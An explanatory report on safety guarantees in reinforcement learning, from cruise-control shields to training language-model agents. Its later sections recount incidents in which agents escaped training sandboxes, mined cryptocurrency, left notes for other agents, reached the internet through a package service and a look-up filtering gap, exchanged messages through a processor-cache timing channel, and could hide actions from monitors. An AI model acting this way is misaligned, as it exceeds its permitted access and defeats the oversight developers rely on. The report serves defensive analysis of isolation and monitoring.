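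Looking further ahead also has a drawback, because the possible error grows with every step. In the speed-limit example it grows by 0.01 a step, so with a horizon of 11 steps, a car that can't brake has no safe plan at a speed of 0.9, even if it never accelerates. Anderson and colleagues tried several horizons and found that very long ones increased the number of violations on some tasks, including cruise control. They used five steps for all tasks.

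The theorem doesn't cover the initial random policy, since there is no model yet to check its actions against. On a test track, an untrained network would make ten drives with nothing to stop it from crashing. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting from a cautious model and refining it as data come in. The engineers could also collect the first data with a human driver, though a careful driver would provide few examples of late braking.

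### How many violations SPICE prevented

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with CPO and with a version of SPICE that used a different shield. This shield relied on a learned critic, a neural network trained to predict whether an action will lead to a violation later on. The table gives the number of safety violations during training:

| Task | SPICE | Learned critic | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
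| Obstacle 2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| Cruise control | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| Road, 2D | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on every task where CPO had any, and its policies usually performed nearly as well. It had fewer violations than the learned critic on five tasks and more on three, including cruise control, where it had about twice as many. Anderson and colleagues report that the critic had 3.77 times as many violations as SPICE on average (a geometric mean), but the ratio falls to about 1.09 without mountain car and the first obstacle task.

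They suggest two reasons for the poor results on three tasks. The linear approximation may be too inaccurate, and the critic can learn to recognise actions that cause trouble long after SPICE's horizon. The half-second example above shows how this could happen in cruise control.

These counts are not comparable with those from other papers, even on tasks with the same names. On mountain car, CPO had 3.6 violations per run in the 2020 experiments and 2,374 in 2022. On noisy road, it had 8,526.4 in 2020 and none in 2022. Three researchers worked on both papers, so differences between research groups are likely to be at least as large.

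### Widening a safe region

Alternatively, engineers can start with a small region where the agent is known to be safe and collect data only there until the data justify a larger one. Suppose they are sure only that the car can brake at 2 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it must keep 25 metres away, but it can safely test its brakes at that distance. If the test shows braking of at least 4.5 m/s², the car can safely approach to about 11 metres. By repeating the test at one speed after another, the agent can learn that the original limits were too cautious.

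A braking test at 10 m/s says something about 11 m/s only if braking strength changes gradually with speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues make this assumption precise by limiting how fast the dynamics can change from one state to the next. They also use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is small near the data and grows further away. The model must be well calibrated, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

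$$\|f(x,u) - \mu(x,u)\|_1 \le \beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

for all states and actions at once and throughout training. Here $f$ is the real dynamics and $\beta$ sets the width of the margin.

They define the safe region with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that control engineers use to prove stability. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It updates the policy and finds the largest region in which the Lyapunov function falls at every step, even with the worst dynamics inside the margin.
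2. Within that region, it picks the action whose result is most uncertain, provided that even the worst result stays inside.
3. It carries out the action and adds the measurement to the model, which narrows the margin.

The engineers have to supply a suitable Lyapunov function and a first policy that is safe in some small region. Even the first policy then has a guarantee, which SPICE can't offer. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Their starting model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy was safe only when the pendulum was close to upright. After 50 measurements the safe region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen.

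To make learning faster, however, they fixed $\beta$ at 2 instead of using the larger value from their theory. The bound then holds with high probability at any single state, but not at every state at once. With thousands of states, it could be quite likely to fail at one or more of them.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to plans of several steps. Each plan has to be safe under all dynamics consistent with the data and end in a safe set. The second condition removes the weakness of SPICE's short horizon. In the half-second example, the shield would reject the plan because it doesn't end with enough room to brake.

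### Ruling out candidate models

Engineers sometimes know the form of the model but not which version is right. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of candidate models, each with a verified controller. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model on the list. The algorithm removes a model whenever an observation contradicts it, which gives the agent more actions to choose from.

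For example, suppose the car's maximum braking could be 3, 4 or 5 m/s². From 10 m/s it would need 16.7, 12.5 or 10 metres to stop, so it has to keep more than 16.7 metres away until it has more information. One second of full braking slows it by 3, 4 or 5 m/s, so the drop in speed shows which value is correct. A more active version of the algorithm chooses safe actions like this one to tell the models apart.

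The guarantee holds if the correct model is on the list. No observation can contradict that model, so it stays on the list, and every action the agent takes is safe under it. The agent doesn't need to identify which model is correct.

Fulton and Platzer produce the list of candidate models by editing a verified model and its proof together, for instance by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move. They tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent never crashed, while their 2018 method, which lets the agent try anything once its single model has failed, crashed 204 times. The new method also collected more reward. But this test satisfied the theorem's main assumption, so it provides little evidence about what happens when all the candidates are wrong.

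### Tests on a real car

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but in 2026 two overlapping groups of researchers at ETH Zurich tested learned models on a small remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind tyre obstacles, with 60 decisions a second and delays in both the controls and the measurements.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that limits the expected total cost of an episode. The agent has a cautious policy to fall back on, called the prior policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took that action and then followed the prior policy. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the estimate is 5, the prior policy takes over. If more data later reduce the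 estimate to 3, the agent may take the action.

The prior policy on the real car came from a physics simulator. In five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the prior policy.

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, uses no backup policy. It draws many possible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in all of them. In both simulated tasks with Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit, while using only the average model broke it. On the real car, after training on recorded drives, SBSRL stayed within the limit in three runs, while a version that relied on the average estimate had higher costs. An average can hide a single plausible model in which the car hits the tyres, so it makes sense to check the models separately.

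Both systems improved on their starting policies while learning on real hardware, which is encouraging. But their guarantees are much weaker than a worst-case proof, because both methods limit expected cost. In SBSRL's car test, that cost was the energy lost in collisions, so a run can count as safe even if the car sometimes hits the tyres, which is reasonable for a toy car but not for a real one.

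The theory also covers an idealised version of what ran on the car. SBSRL's proof requires enough sampled models for one to be close to the truth, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the car's 45-dimensional observation, Vignola and colleagues instead used a group of neural networks, without a proof that any of them was close enough.

### Whether the margin of error is right

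All these methods require an estimate of how wrong the learned model could be. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) write that the fundamental assumption of this kind of learning is that the model's predictions contain the real transitions with high probability, and that most neural networks have difficulty meeting it in practice. They train their network to give large uncertainties away from its data, which reduces the problem but doesn't prove that the uncertainties are large enough.

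The problem is easier with a finite number of states, where the agent can count how often each transition occurs. Even then, a single best estimate of each probability isn't enough. If an action has never led to a crash in 100 attempts, the best estimate of the risk is zero, but the real risk could easily be 2%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore learns a set of plausible probabilities and builds a shield that is safe for all of them. The shield is safe with high confidence at any point in training and becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together, but assumes that the engineers already know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.

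For continuous systems, some recent methods use conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the model's errors on data kept out of training. For example, if 99% of those errors are below half a metre, the margin is about half a metre. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses such margins to check whether a system will probably stay safe for a fixed number of steps. Conformal prediction works with any neural network, but the ordinary version assumes that new data resemble the data used to set the margin, and a policy that is still learning keeps visiting new states. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses an adaptive version. Adaptive methods widen the margin after the model has made too many large errors, which may be too late if one of those errors caused a crash.

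### When the model is wrong

A wrong model affects each guarantee differently:

| Method | What must be true | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL | The hand-built model contains every real transition | Any policy in the run may crash, and the algorithm never corrects the model |
| SPICE | Large prediction errors are rare in every state | The shield may approve an unsafe action, though the next model will include the resulting data |
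| Berkenkamp and colleagues | The real dynamics lie within the margin | The "safe" region may contain unsafe states, and the agent may explore them |
| Fulton and Platzer | The correct model is on the list | An action may be unsafe although every remaining model permits it |
| SOOPER | The margin is right and the prior policy is safe | The prior policy may take over too late, or may itself exceed the limit |
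| SBSRL | At least one sampled model is close to the truth | The real cost may exceed the limit although every sampled cost is below it |

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm has a further problem if observations contradict every model on the list. The published version lets the agent take any action that is safe under all remaining models, so if none remain, it allows every action. A practical version should switch to an emergency controller instead.

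A changing environment is a particular problem because the theories behind SOOPER, SBSRL and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues all assume that the dynamics stay the same. Under that assumption, each new measurement can only narrow the range of possibilities. If the brakes wear out, old measurements still count as evidence for braking power that the car no longer has. Engineers could discard old data or widen the margin over time, but they would need to know how fast the brakes can deteriorate.

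Software like Fulton and Platzer's can also compare each observed step with the model's prediction and raise an alarm if they disagree. The alarm comes in time only if there is enough room left to stop. Suppose the brakes have weakened from 5 to 4 m/s² and the car is approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s. If it brakes fully from 20 metres away, it will stop with 7.5 metres to spare, and the engineers can correct the model afterwards. If it only starts braking at 11 metres, the software will detect the same error, but the car will still crash.

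## Training language-model agents that can act on real systems

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that run code, use software tools and sometimes access the internet. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug, and works on it over many steps by writing commands that a computer carries out. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights.

By the time developers test a model before release, hundreds or thousands of its checkpoints have already run commands. The argument for verifying every policy applies unless those commands can reach only a disposable copy of a computer, in which case the run is like training in a simulator. In several recent incidents, developers were wrong about whether the commands were confined in this way.

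### Incidents during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a case in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred in several runs. They coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the commands responsible. It had opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

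No task instructions included this behaviour, and completing the tasks did not require it. The researchers describe it as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. The logs are good evidence that the agent issued the commands, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, because showing that would require a comparison with the model before training. For the argument about safe training runs, the cause matters less than the fact that the agent acted outside its intended sandbox while it was still learning.

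OpenAI had similar trouble in May 2026. According to its technical report, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get access through an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note on the same service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the notes.

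The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, happened in July during cybersecurity evaluations, not training. But the model mainly responsible had trained while the notes and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later review of one training run that contributed to this model. Agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as the run went on, and training reinforced these attempts. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. A test of an early checkpoint would therefore have underestimated the problem, much as an early check would have missed the later drop in safety that Corsi and colleagues found in their robot.

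Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that another OpenAI agent reached the live internet during training on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of address look-ups and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

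The harm was trivial in this case, and the reward already penalised the behaviour correctly. However, a penalty only affects later versions of the network and can't recall a message the current version has sent.

Other disclosures are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that OpenAI's models accessed US government websites "during training and evaluation", but that phrase doesn't specify how much happened in each. Anthropic's decision in October to cut internet access for its internal evaluations, mentioned in Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, concerns testing, not training. Public cases are also a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI itself says the industry has no clear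 standard for reporting unexpected behaviour during training.

### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

Language models are transformers, a type of network that decides at each step how much attention to pay to each earlier piece of text. It turns a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into weights with the softmax function,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and uses them to take a weighted average. Unlike ReLU networks, attention and softmax are not piecewise linear, as Marzari and colleagues point out. Splitting can still tighten the bounds, but it never reduces the problem to linear pieces.

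The bounds can also be very loose. Suppose the model takes a weighted average of two values that are both 10, and the uncertain scores allow each weight to lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights always add up to 1, so the average is always 10. Simple interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and puts the average anywhere from 5.4 to 14.6. A better verifier would use the constraint that the weights add up to 1, but it would have to track many such relationships through dozens of layers, over a text whose length varies.

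A second problem, which even a perfect verifier would not solve, is that random sampling usually makes every command possible. The software typically draws each token of a command from probabilities produced by softmax, which never makes a probability exactly zero. The weights therefore make no difference to worst-case safety, as with Gaussian exploration noise. Some software discards the least likely tokens, which makes the weights matter again, but the proof would then have to cover the remaining tokens for every text the model might read.

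The text an agent might read is also a problem, because nobody has a worst-case model of the internet. Engineers can put a limit on how hard a lead car brakes, but a web page can contain anything, including instructions addressed to the agent, and the server can send something different next time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens can take $10^{5000}$ forms. A model that allows all of them is correct, but for almost any useful agent, a verifier using that model would probably find a reply that makes the agent do something harmful.

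An agent's environment may also include other agents. Marzari and colleagues ask when verifying each agent separately is enough to guarantee the safety of a team. In OpenAI's training runs, a single note asking for a file was fairly harmless, but the danger came from many agents reading the notes and building on one another's discoveries.

Finally, a proof needs a set of unsafe states. For cruise control this is $d \le 0$, but for a software agent the same command can be harmless in one task and disastrous in another. Copying a customer database to an outside server is theft unless the task is to back it up there. The ROME researchers group the problems they found under safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness, with examples such as drifting from the goal or concealing a side objective. OpenAI counts as misalignment any behaviour that circumvents restrictions or pursues goals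 beyond reasonable expectations. These descriptions are sensible for a human reviewer, but a verifier can't test whether an expectation is reasonable.

### What can be checked without the weights

Engineers can instead state precisely what the surrounding software will let any model do. A spending limit is the simplest example. Let $c$ be the amount spent so far, $C$ the limit, and $p$ the most that a requested action could cost. The software carries out the action if

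$$c + p \le C$$

and otherwise refuses it. Refusing leaves $c$ unchanged, so spending never exceeds the limit. This is the induction behind the shield, and it holds for any network, including one whose weights change during a task.

| Part of the proof | Cruise control | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | The gap is zero or less | Spending is above the limit |
| Invariant | Enough room to brake | Spending is at or below the limit |
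| Backup controller | Brake fully | Refuse the request |
| Worst-case model | How hard each car can brake | The most each action can cost |

The backup controller is easier to find for a language-model agent than for a car, where doing nothing may cause a crash. The agent can usually refuse a request safely, but if it has moved a user's files to a temporary folder, it might need permission to move them back.

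The proof still depends on correct software. Suppose the spending limit is $100, agents have spent $90, and two of them request $8 each at once. If the software checks both requests before recording either, it approves both and the total reaches $106. It has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next. A training run with thousands of parallel agents would probably expose this mistake quickly.

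Engineers can check isolation in a similar way. They draw an arrow from one machine or service to another whenever the first can send data to the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the sandbox to the internet, the sandbox is isolated, and a computer can check this in moments even for a large network. OpenAI's sandboxes in May had no arrow straight to the internet, but they had one to the package service, which had one to the internet. The design relied on that service to fetch only packages. Engineers running a worst-case check would assume that an agent might make any service it can reach do anything, and they would have found the route before training began. The drawback of isolation is that agents can't download packages during the run, so the engineers have to copy the packages the agents need into the sandbox beforehand.

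Permissions determine which files, accounts and services an agent may use. They are easy to enforce, but it is also easy to grant too many. Agents wrote OpenAI's early notes with shared credentials that the company had given them for installing software, so they needed no security flaw, and a permission check would have approved every note. ROME needed access to processors to do its tasks, and a rule granting that access would also have allowed mining. A limit on computing time would at least have capped the waste.

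It also helps to make actions reversible. The environment software that *Let It Flow* describes can reset an environment to its starting state, which would restore any files an agent deleted inside it. But a reset can't undo a connection to an outside machine, a sent email or a leaked password, so reversibility works only together with isolation. If a task needs an irreversible action, the software can hold that action until a person approves it.

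The check should happen where the action takes effect. For example, ROME's agent framework can intercept destructive commands before they run, but an agent that writes programs could delete files from inside a program instead. A rule that the operating system enforces on the files themselves applies in both cases.

### Channels that nobody modelled

A proof of isolation covers only the connections included in the system diagram, so it can miss routes like those found in OpenAI's training environments. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed many connections from these environments but kept some for measurements, logs and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then set AI agents to attack the remaining services. In almost every one, the agents found flaws that gave them some form of internet access.

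OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, replacing the live internet with a stored "offline world" of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the testing agents still found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. They also found a way to exchange messages by changing the contents of a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. An ordinary network map would not show this channel. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

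These discoveries are a reason to prefer removing connections to improving filters, because nobody has to prove that a removed service's code is correct. They are also a reason to treat isolation as a matter of degree, since an agent that can send a few bits to its neighbour does far less damage than one that can log in to a stranger's server.

### Testing checkpoints and watching the run

If the boundary may have holes, developers also want to know how each checkpoint behaves. OpenAI states in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The announcement doesn't specify which checkpoints the company will test, how often, or what result would stop a run. This goes further than testing only the final model, but it is much weaker than a commitment to approve every checkpoint before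 it acts.

Verification would cover every checkpoint and every permitted input, whereas testing a sample of checkpoints can miss violations both in the checkpoints tested and in those skipped. Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, each of which performs 5,000 tasks during training, and the developers test every 50th checkpoint on 3,000 tasks. If they see no violations, they can be 95% confident that a tested checkpoint breaks the rules in fewer than about one task in 1,000, provided the test tasks resemble the training tasks. At that rate, the checkpoint could still commit five violations during its share of training. The other 980 checkpoints are untested, and a tendency to break the rules that appears just after one test could go undetected for 49 checkpoints.

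The tests also have to reproduce the conditions of training. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A developer who tested checkpoints in that setting could get reassuring results about models that behave quite differently during training.

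OpenAI's main addition is a requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitoring covers every checkpoint that acts and uses the real tasks, so it avoids both gaps in sampling.

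But a monitor mostly reacts to actions after they happen. An agent can delete a database in a second, while OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. The monitor can also fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions a flaw, found by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI reports that it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

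OpenAI also now requires a simulated attack on the training environment before each frontier run, according to Clubic. Checking once per run takes far less work than checking every checkpoint, and a proof about the boundary would not need to be repeated as the weights changed. But the result of a simulated attack depends on the attackers' skill. If the run produces a checkpoint that is better at finding flaws than the agents that tested the boundary, it may find one they missed.
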